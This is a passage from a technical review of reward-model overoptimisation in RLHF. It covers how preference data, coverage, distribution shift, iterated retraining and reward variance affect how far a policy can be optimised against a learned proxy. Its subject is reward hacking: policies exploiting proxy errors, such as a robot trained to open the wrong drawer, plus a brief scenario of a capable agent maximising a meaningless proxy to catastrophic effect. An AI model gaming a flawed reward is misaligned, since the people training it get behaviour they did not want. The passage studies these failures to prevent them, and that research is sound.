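|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't clearly distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6B proxy the two fit about equally well, and with noisy labels log M does slightly better. Paired tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies when the labels are exact. The two curves are hard to separate over this range of M anyway, because when they are matched at both ends they differ in the middle by only about 4% of the total rise.

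The experiment also doesn't match the assumptions of the proof. The test prompts and their responses were new, and each training response appeared in just one pair. Taken literally, the model implies no gain under those conditions, because if rewards are independent, nothing can be learned about one response from another. The "responses" in the theory therefore have to stand for something like kinds of response, which recur across prompts. That reading is reasonable, but it means the experiment supports the formula better than it supports the mechanism. The gold scores were also skewed towards low values in all four prompts examined, rather than normally distributed, so the formula seems to work even when its assumptions don't hold exactly.

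The team increased M by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so larger datasets were also more diverse. Each training update used 600 comparisons, and training made a single pass over the data, so the proxy received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. Some of the apparent effect of data may therefore be an effect of longer training.

The fits cover only the peak gold reward over N, so they test how gold reward depends on data when search is well tuned, but not the joint formula with its minimum. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, since tilting only reweights existing responses, and they used a model as the gold judge. They list human preferences and policy training among the next steps.

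*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines pipelines that collect new preferences, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again in every round. Pooling the preference data from all rounds reduced overoptimisation more than sampling from the rounds or using only the latest one. The advantage was clearest when the policy had moved between 50 and 200 nats, so the benefit of the extra data depended on that distance.

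A count of comparisons also leaves out how informative each one is. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the researchers built preference pairs by setting the best of N responses against a random one or against the worst. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller dataset needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. (N here describes data collection, and the result concerns the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of a final policy.)

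### Which outputs the data cover

Comparisons help only if they bear on the outputs that the optimiser might choose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) express this with two numbers in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. One is ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error over the starting policy's outputs. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the starting policy with a better policy that the developers want to match. C is the ratio of the better policy's probability of an output to the starting policy's, averaged over the better policy's outputs. If the better policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100.

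They prove that every method of selecting outputs has cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least ε√C/4. A small average error is therefore little comfort when good answers are rare. For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term C/N reflects the risk that none of the N candidates is good. The term ε√N is there because best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable as before, so the mean squared error over the selected outputs can be up to N times ε². Search and reward-model error multiply in this term, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the harm really does grow this way.

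When C = 10 and ε = 0.01, increasing N from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound from 0.20 to 0.33. With C unchanged and ε = 0.001, the same increase lowers it from 0.11 to 0.04. In the usual theory ε² is proportional to 1/M, so the more accurate model needs about 100 times as much data. The best N in this bound grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), which means it grows as the cube root of M. The KL budget should then rise with log M, as in the model of Aouad and colleagues, but only a third as fast. The two rates need not match, because this bound covers the worst case and their model describes the best case.

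Other methods can avoid the harm from excess search, however. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-N that raises an output's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A separate parameter controls how conservative the method is, and the method's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) obtains a similar separation for win rates. Its bound multiplies the reward model's error by a regularisation parameter, and extra samples only improve the bound.

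Huang and colleagues tested the cautious method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where gold reward was whether the answer was correct. Its value depended on the reward model. On grade-school mathematics with 8,192 candidates, best-of-N with a weak reward model lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but did not tune N. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant.

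### Too little data, or too bold an optimiser?

Scarce data can make unrestrained search harmful as well as useless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy without limit. Assuming that the gold rewards of different outcomes are independent, the paper shows that the proxy must contain at least D/α bits of information about gold reward to keep the average result above a safety threshold. α is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with a chance of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a chance slightly above the gold reward from optimising a meaningless proxy.

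If these chances are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, and with α at one in a million the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any positive amount of information lets some proxy improve on the uninformed baseline if the agent optimises gently.

This harm depends on the assumption, which Aouad and colleagues do not make, that maximising a meaningless proxy gives worse results than acting without training. For example, a supremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world, while an untrained one falls over. The independence assumption is also demanding, because it rules out generalisation. The bound keeps the same form if gold reward is constant within known groups of outcomes, but real generalisation is messier.

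Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that much of overoptimisation comes from the algorithm failing to use the available information well, rather than from a shortage of information. They add a χ² (chi-squared) penalty to the KL penalty. The added term in effect penalises the policy's own coverage coefficient and, like a Rényi penalty, is stricter than KL about large increases in probability.

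In one example, a prompt has four possible answers. The safe answer has gold reward 0.5, and the starting policy gives it half the time. Of two rare answers, one has gold reward 1 and the other 0, but which one is unknown. With n preference pairs, the starting policy gives each rare answer with probability 1/(2n). The fourth answer is worthless and has the remaining probability. For n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare answer. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may learn the wrong one.

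Average gold reward at β = 0.05 works out as follows.

| | Rare answers missing, reward model wrong | Reward model right |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| KL and χ² penalties | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the wrong reward model, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Adding the χ² penalty cuts this to 0.5% with the same data and reward model. No algorithm could have identified the best answer from those data, but the policy could still have kept to the safe one. A better choice of β also helps, since the KL penalty alone reaches about 0.47 if β is near 0.15.

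Data that identified the good rare answer would have prevented both the missed reward of 1 and the drop below 0.5, so the drop cannot be blamed on the optimiser alone. With such data, the bold optimiser would have been the better choice. At this β, adding the χ² penalty raises gold reward by 0.48 when the reward model is wrong and lowers it by 0.48 when the reward model is right.

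## How the policy's own movement changes the error it meets

So far, this report has used a single number, such as the noise level s or the root-mean-square error ε, to describe how wrong a reward model is. Each is an average over some set of outputs, usually the starting policy's. Optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces, so the average error over those outputs changes too, even if the reward model stays the same.

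*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines two distributions. The training distribution pairs the prompts used for labelling with the starting policy's responses, while the policy-induced distribution pairs the prompts used for evaluation with the current policy's responses. Developers usually measure error on the training distribution, but the optimiser acts on scores for the policy-induced distribution.

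### One reward model, two average errors

Suppose a reward model is off by 0.1 on the kinds of output that are common in its preference data, and by 1.0 on the kinds that are rare there. If a policy writes the rare kinds with probability w, its mean error is

0.1·(1 − w) + 1.0·w = 0.1 + 0.9w.

A starting policy with w = 1% has a mean error of 0.109. If optimisation raises w to 60%, the mean error becomes 0.64, almost six times as large.

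It takes little search to raise the rare kinds from 1% to 60% of outputs. If the optimiser only shifts probability from the common kinds to the rare ones, the KL divergence is 0.6·log(60) + 0.4·log(0.40/0.99), or about 2.1 nats. If every rare output outscores every common one, best-of-N produces the same share with N = 91, since 1 − 0.99^91 is about 0.6.

The next table compares this reward model with a better one, whose error on the rare kinds is only 0.5.

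| Error on rare kinds | w = 1% | w = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.340 |
| 1.0 | 0.109 | 0.640 |

Relative to the top-left cell, moving the policy adds 0.236 to the mean error, using the worse reward model adds 0.005, and doing both adds 0.536. The interaction contrast is 0.295. A test on the starting policy's outputs would barely distinguish the two reward models, although one is much worse for the optimised policy.

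The gold reward lost relative to a better policy depends on the signed errors on both policies' outputs, so mean error doesn't measure it. But if the reward model's scores are unreliable on the policy's current outputs, they are a poor guide for further optimisation.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the starting policy can leave the reward model wrong for a later policy if no reward model in the chosen class matches people's preferences exactly. Training then finds the best compromise for the outputs in the data, and outputs that are rare or missing there may call for a different one.

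Suppose, for example, that a reward model must add the same number of points, c, for every extra paragraph, but an extra paragraph actually makes a short answer 1 point better and a long one 1 point worse. If 99% of the policy's answers are short, the least-squares fit is c = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If 60% are long, it is c = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A reward model trained on the mostly short answers would keep rewarding extra paragraphs after the policy's answers had grown long enough for them to do harm, however many comparisons of those short answers developers had collected.

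Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the existing comparisons to resemble the current policy's outputs. Each comparison's weight is the probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. This requires no new labels or outputs. In summarisation and chatbot experiments, they report better final policies than standard PPO or DPO produced. Since the reweighted reward model learned from the same comparisons, the improvement is good evidence that the shift in outputs caused part of the failure.

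But reweighting can't supply information missing from the data. In the example with w = 60%, each response of a rare kind is 60 times as likely as before, so a pair of them gets a weight of 3,600. Only one pair in 10,000 consists of two such responses, so a few comparisons would dominate the fit. The bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

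Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores depend on the policy that wrote the answers being compared, much as a chess player's Elo rating depends on their opponents. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain mostly As and Bs in equal numbers, the fitted scores put A first, C second and B last. If they contain mostly Bs and Cs, B comes first. Because the ranking changes with the mix of answers, no amount of data can determine which answer is best.

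Munos and colleagues suggest training a preference model, which takes two answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Its target for a given pair does not depend on how often that pair occurs. But a preference model too simple to fit every pair would still have to trade off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and that trade-off would again depend on the data.

### When the optimiser enlarges a small blind spot

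An experiment on robots shows a frozen reward model becoming less suitable as the policy changes. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied visual reward models, which score a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. They used scores from one such model, Robometer, to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A simulator recorded what actually happened, so they could count "wrong-object failures", in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

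Over five runs of Robometer training, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Five runs that rewarded actual completion of the task raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, a change well within the margin of error. In tests on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each type of training, wrong-object failures occurred in 24% of trials after Robometer training and 10% after completion training.

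Before training, Robometer had looked accurate. Luo and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average,

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850,

because only about 17% of failures involved the wrong drawer. Most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise.

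Training raised the wrong-object share of failures to about 34%. If Robometer's accuracy on each kind of failure had stayed the same, this change would have reduced the overall AUROC to about 0.78.

To explain which outcomes increase, Luo and colleagues use the factor e^(r/β) from the optimal KL-penalised policy. For a large β, this factor is approximately 1 + r/β. The share of an outcome therefore changes by a factor of about

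1 + (mean score of the outcome − mean score of all attempts)/β.

On the drawer task, the reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored above the overall average, so both became more common, while failures that achieved little became less common. Wrong-object failures increased even though they scored slightly lower than successes.

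The starting policy matters as much as the reward model in this calculation. On a second task, the robot had to put a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted beforehand that training would favour the decoy in only one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it reduced them from 18% to zero.

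Their rule gave the right prediction in all nine studies of this kind, though they made two of the predictions after training. It is exact only for the ideal policy under weak optimisation, and the nine studies cover just two tasks. When search is strong, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In two runs with a restricted version of the drawer policy, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell.

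Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. The effective fix was to rescore each attempt after digitally returning the unnamed objects to their original places. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the completion reward.

### One round of retraining

If the policy has moved away from the data the reward model was trained on, an obvious remedy is to collect new data from the current policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, tested this over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion.

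1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers add these comparisons to those from earlier rounds, sample from all rounds, or keep only the new ones.
4. They train a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint as before. In some runs they combine it with earlier reward models.
5. They choose where the next policy starts: at the original policy, at the latest one, or in between.
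6. PPO trains that policy for 6,000 steps against the new reward, and the result writes the answers for the next round.

The optimiser in step 6 determines what the next reward model learns from, so later error depends on the path of training as well as on search strength.

Two hypothetical runs begin with the same reward model, which is off by 1.0 on very long answers and on flattering ones, and by 0.1 on the rest. In the first round, chance leads the first run's policy towards long answers and the second's towards flattery. Each run then collects comparisons and retrains its reward model, which reduces the error to 0.1 on the kind of answer its policy had been writing. If a single new policy flatters 60% of the time and otherwise writes ordinary answers, its mean error is 0.64 under the first run's reward model and 0.10 under the second's, even though its KL divergence from the starting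 policy is the same in both cases.

In the experiments, retraining the reward model narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward from round to round when all comparisons were pooled and the policy was reset each time. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distribution of proxy scores again diverged from that of gold scores once the policy had moved far enough. Retraining had extended the region where the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still leave it.

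The starting point in step 5 mattered a great deal. When each round began with the latest policy, some damage carried over. Policies that overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every time. Starting between the two policies gave steady average gains, but the worst runs still did not recover.

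These results show that the policy's history matters, but not all of its effect comes through the reward model. A policy that has been optimised for a long time writes less varied answers, which itself makes further improvement harder. The experiments used eight random seeds for almost every method, which is more than usual, but the models were small and the judge was another model.

### Rewards that work only for the policy they grew up with

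Path dependence also raises the question of whether a learned reward is useful for training a different policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated environments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, collecting comparisons as the policy improved, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

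McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, but the original policy's training budget varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each budget, they trained ten reward models, then five fresh policies on each model. Larger budgets produced better original policies but worse fresh ones.

The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so more optimisation must have changed what they contained. The comparisons covered behaviour of widely varying quality with 1 million steps, but were mostly between good attempts with 8 million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model trained on the latter was poor at guiding an untrained policy, whose behaviour was nothing like the data. They did not test this explanation by changing the data directly.

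A simpler environment, with two rooms on a 20-by-20 grid, made the errors visible. The original policies stayed mostly in the inner room, where the reward was, so the comparisons included little data from the outer room. Some reward models gave spuriously high scores there. These errors did not harm the original policies, but they often harmed fresh policies trained on a single reward model, some of which earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models left the original policies' performance unchanged and brought every fresh policy up to at least the level of its original.

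The effect isn't universal. On a smaller 10-by-10 grid, training the first policy for longer did not noticeably harm fresh policies, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues also warn that their tasks have simple rewards, and that what helps there may not help in larger systems.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the fresh-policy test with rewards that researchers had corrected using preferences. New policies did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The corrected reward was therefore accurate only for a particular amount of search, and the researchers advise training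 new policies for the same number of steps as they used during correction.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Collecting new labels is slow, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model during training without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next word. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After every policy update, R2M adjusts this component and the final scoring layer, treating the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one.

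R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5% with Llama 3 8B as the policy, and from 21.9% to 24.8% with Qwen2.5 3B. On a summarisation task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%.

Huang and colleagues ran controls to find the source of the gains. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama score to 25.4%, below the result without R2M. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, raised it to 31.0%, but the same update lowered the summarisation win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Frequent retraining is therefore not a safeguard by itself, and the effect of an update rule depends on the task.

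It is less clear that R2M works by tracking the policy's movement. The held-out comparisons came from a standard dataset, not from the optimised policy, so higher accuracy on them could simply mean a better reward model. R2M also takes its preferred answers from the reward model's own ranking, which could entrench that model's mistakes. The tables report one score per setting, without the variation between runs.

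In R2M, the reward model's error on an answer can depend on which policy wrote it. Two policies that write the same answer have different hidden states, so the same reward-model parameters can score it differently.

### When history stops mattering

Path dependence need not last for ever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In RLHF, the reward model's scores shape the policy, whose outputs the reward model then has to score.

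Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. The model's average loss on D(θ) is its performative risk. Repeated retraining finds the parameters that best fit D(θ) for the current θ, uses them as the new θ, and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

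A forecasting example based on one of theirs shows the difference. An event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance. A forecaster who starts at 50% observes a frequency of 70% and forecasts 70% next. Repeating this gives frequencies of 74% and then 74.8%, and the forecast settles at 75%, which is stable. But a forecast of 83.3%, though too high, has a lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the event more predictable.

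Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and D(θ) does not respond too strongly to changes in θ. The effect of earlier models then fades. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

RLHF does not generally meet these conditions. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy trained with PPO. The size of that change depends partly on the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two answers that the starting policy gives equally often. The optimal KL-penalised policy gives the first with probability σ(Δ/β), where Δ is its lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty. If retraining changes Δ from −0.01 to 0.01, this probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5%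 at β = 0.1, but from almost zero to almost one at β = 0.001. This optimiser setting therefore affects whether retraining is stable. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a misspecified reward may make the policy change discontinuously.

The theory also assumes that the same reward model always produces the same data, whenever it is used. This assumption fails if each round continues from the latest policy, because the policy's outputs then depend on earlier reward models as well as the current one. Restarting from the original policy each round removes that particular dependence, which is consistent with the robustness of restarting in the iterated experiments.

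Convergence would not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Even low performative risk would not guarantee good outputs, because it concerns only the accuracy of predictions, and a policy that wrote only mediocre answers might be very easy to score accurately.

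### What an experiment can hold fixed

To measure the effect of search alone, one would like to vary the optimiser while keeping reward-model error constant. In the first example of this section, that means keeping the mean error at 0.109 as w rises from 1% to 60%. The error on the rare kinds would have to fall from 1.0 to 0.115, which requires a different reward model. The experiment would then have changed two causes instead of one. (Even accuracy measured on the current policy's outputs does not determine how well training will go, since the spread of the rewards matters too.)

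Experimenters can instead keep the reward model's parameters fixed, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022. The measured effect of search then includes the rise in error as the policy moves away from the data. Or they can fix the rule for collecting comparisons and retraining, as McKinney and colleagues did when they varied the training budget. The effect of search then includes its effect on the data, and d in the failure function L(o, r, d) stands for a way of collecting data rather than a particular dataset.

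Gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy can be positive or negative depending on whether the reward model or the retraining rule is held fixed. In the experiments on iterated RLHF, policies trained against the first reward model had negative gold reward beyond about 200 nats from the starting policy. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original policy still had positive gold reward at similar distances. Anyone who reports the effect of 200 nats of optimisation on gold reward therefore has to say which was held fixed.

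## Why a more accurate reward model can give a worse policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as people or a gold model do. But a more accurate reward model can give a worse policy, as the noise and exploit examples show. In the noise example, accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π, which is 75% for s = 1. In the exploit example with q = 0.001, accuracy is 99.8%, because the reward model misranks almost only pairs that contain one exploit. Yet best-of-1,000 gives an average gold reward of 2.29 with the noisy model and −1.97 with the exploitable one.

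Accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but the optimiser's search concentrates on a few of them. Ranking every pair correctly would solve this problem for best-of-N. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfect ranking is not enough for reinforcement learning.

### Reward variance

Their argument also depends on reward variance, which for a given prompt is the variance of the reward model's scores over the outputs that the policy writes. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy, so it is high when the reward model clearly separates the outputs that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them closer together without changing their order reduces the variance but leaves accuracy unchanged.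 Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, need this separation. A language model turns internal numbers called logits into probabilities, with each probability proportional to e^logit. In the simplest case, known as a tabular policy, every output has its own adjustable logit. Following the exact gradient of the average score then changes each logit at the rate

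probability of the output × (its score − the average score).

If all the likely outputs score close to the average, the logits hardly move, however well the reward model ranks the outputs.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is for the starting policy. The result covers language models in general, not only tabular policies, and it holds whatever the accuracy. The constant in front depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the length of the outputs and how sensitive the logits are to the model's parameters. It was already known that low variance makes the gradient small. The new step is a proof that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

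The exponent means that cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The actual time can rise by more. For example, without a KL penalty, multiplying every score by 0.01 makes training take 100 times as long, but it cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000, which raises the minimum time only about 22-fold.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

A second theorem shows that, for any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gain in gold reward takes arbitrarily long. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one under which the gain takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of some sufficiently good output.

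Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, the starting policy produces each equally often, and their gold rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Reward model A ranks all the answers correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 0.01. Reward model B gives the best answer a score of 1 and ranks the other 999 in reverse order, with scores between 0 and 0.01. B correctly orders only the 0.2% of pairs that include the best answer, but its reward variance is about 120 times A's.

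The table gives the average gold reward after best-of-10 and after 2,000 units of policy-gradient training at the rate above. The starting policy averages 0.50.

| | Best-of-10 | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A (accuracy 100%) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| B (accuracy 0.2%) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Best-of-10 uses only the ranking, so the squeezed scores do no harm. With B, it finds the best answer in about 1% of searches and otherwise returns the worst candidate. Policy-gradient training takes small steps in proportion to differences in score. With A, these steps are so small that the policy barely changes. With B, training is slow for the first 1,000 units because the best answer is rare, but then the policy moves almost entirely to that answer.

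Which of the two reward models is better depends on the optimiser, so no number g(r) can represent the reward model's separate contribution to failure.

Rescaling the scores does not necessarily solve the problem. Multiplying A's scores by 100 would make them equal to the gold rewards, but the policy would still average less than 0.7 after the same training time. In practice, optimisers estimate the gradient from a sample of outputs, and rescaling amplifies the noise in that estimate along with the gradient. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. Putting all reward models on a common scale does not necessarily help either, because a reward model might use most of its range to separate gibberish from sensible text and have little left to distinguish between the answers that the policy actually writes.

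The theorem does not imply that inaccurate reward models are better. B is useful only because the few judgements it gets right concern the best answer. If it had given the score of 1 to the worst answer, training would have been just as fast and the resulting policy terrible. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. Their comparison also assumes exact gradients and limited training time. With enough training, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to push gold reward back down.

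### The starting policy matters too

A third theorem, also for tabular policies, shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Suppose that a prompt has two very good answers, and that each reward model gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that gives the first answer fairly often will improve quickly with the first reward model. With the second, it may take arbitrarily long to improve, because it almost never gives the answer that model rewards. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second answer. The theorem compares starting policies with the same average gold reward, so the difference doesn't come from one policy being better at the start.

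*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends this by showing that a reward model's mistake can speed up training. Say the best answer to a prompt has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A decent answer has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and many bad answers, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. If the policy trains on the gold reward, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the decent answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37. The decent answer gains so much faster that the best answer's probability falls at first.

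If the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this kind of error grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. They assume that raising the logit of one answer does not directly affect the others. If the decent answer resembles the best one, learning the decent answer can help the policy learn the best one, and the delay may not occur.

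Under best-of-N with ten candidates, the same error lowers the average gold reward in this example from 0.78 to −0.32, because most sets of ten contain no copy of the best answer and the reward model no longer distinguishes the decent answer from the bad ones. Whether the error helps or hurts therefore depends on the optimiser, since the answers, scores and starting policy are the same in both cases.

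Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a full point only when the answer met both. When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with half points but both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some very unequal cases, though, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the untrained model satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

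### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs drawn from the policy's own outputs and the UltraFeedback dataset, with the share from the policy's outputs ranging from 100% to 0%. They built a sixth by reducing the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they trained policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computing power than PPO.

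| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's outputs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold model raised gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy did better than training directly on the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

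Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful, because there are only six models and the researchers built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise and fall together, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two matters.

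The experiment does show a problem with measuring accuracy on other models' outputs. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the policy's own answers gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimisation. This is the distribution problem from the previous section, but here it exists before training has changed the policy.

The team then trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in gold reward.

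### How well accuracy predicts the result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how often accuracy misleads in practice. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model with the same settings.

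The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, so more accurate proxies tended to give better policies. But proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different policies. The link was especially unreliable within a subject. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the result on mathematics under best-of-N, but only at 0.15 under PPO.

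Accuracy best predicted the result of best-of-N when the test set paired middling answers with poor ones, but it was a better predictor for PPO when the set paired very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively and so depends more on how well the reward model scores very good answers.

Using test answers from the policy's own model raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N, to 0.64. This seems to conflict with what Razin and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that the ten reward models differed only in label noise, which probably reduces accuracy on all models' outputs about equally, whereas reward models trained on different kinds of data can be accurate on different outputs.

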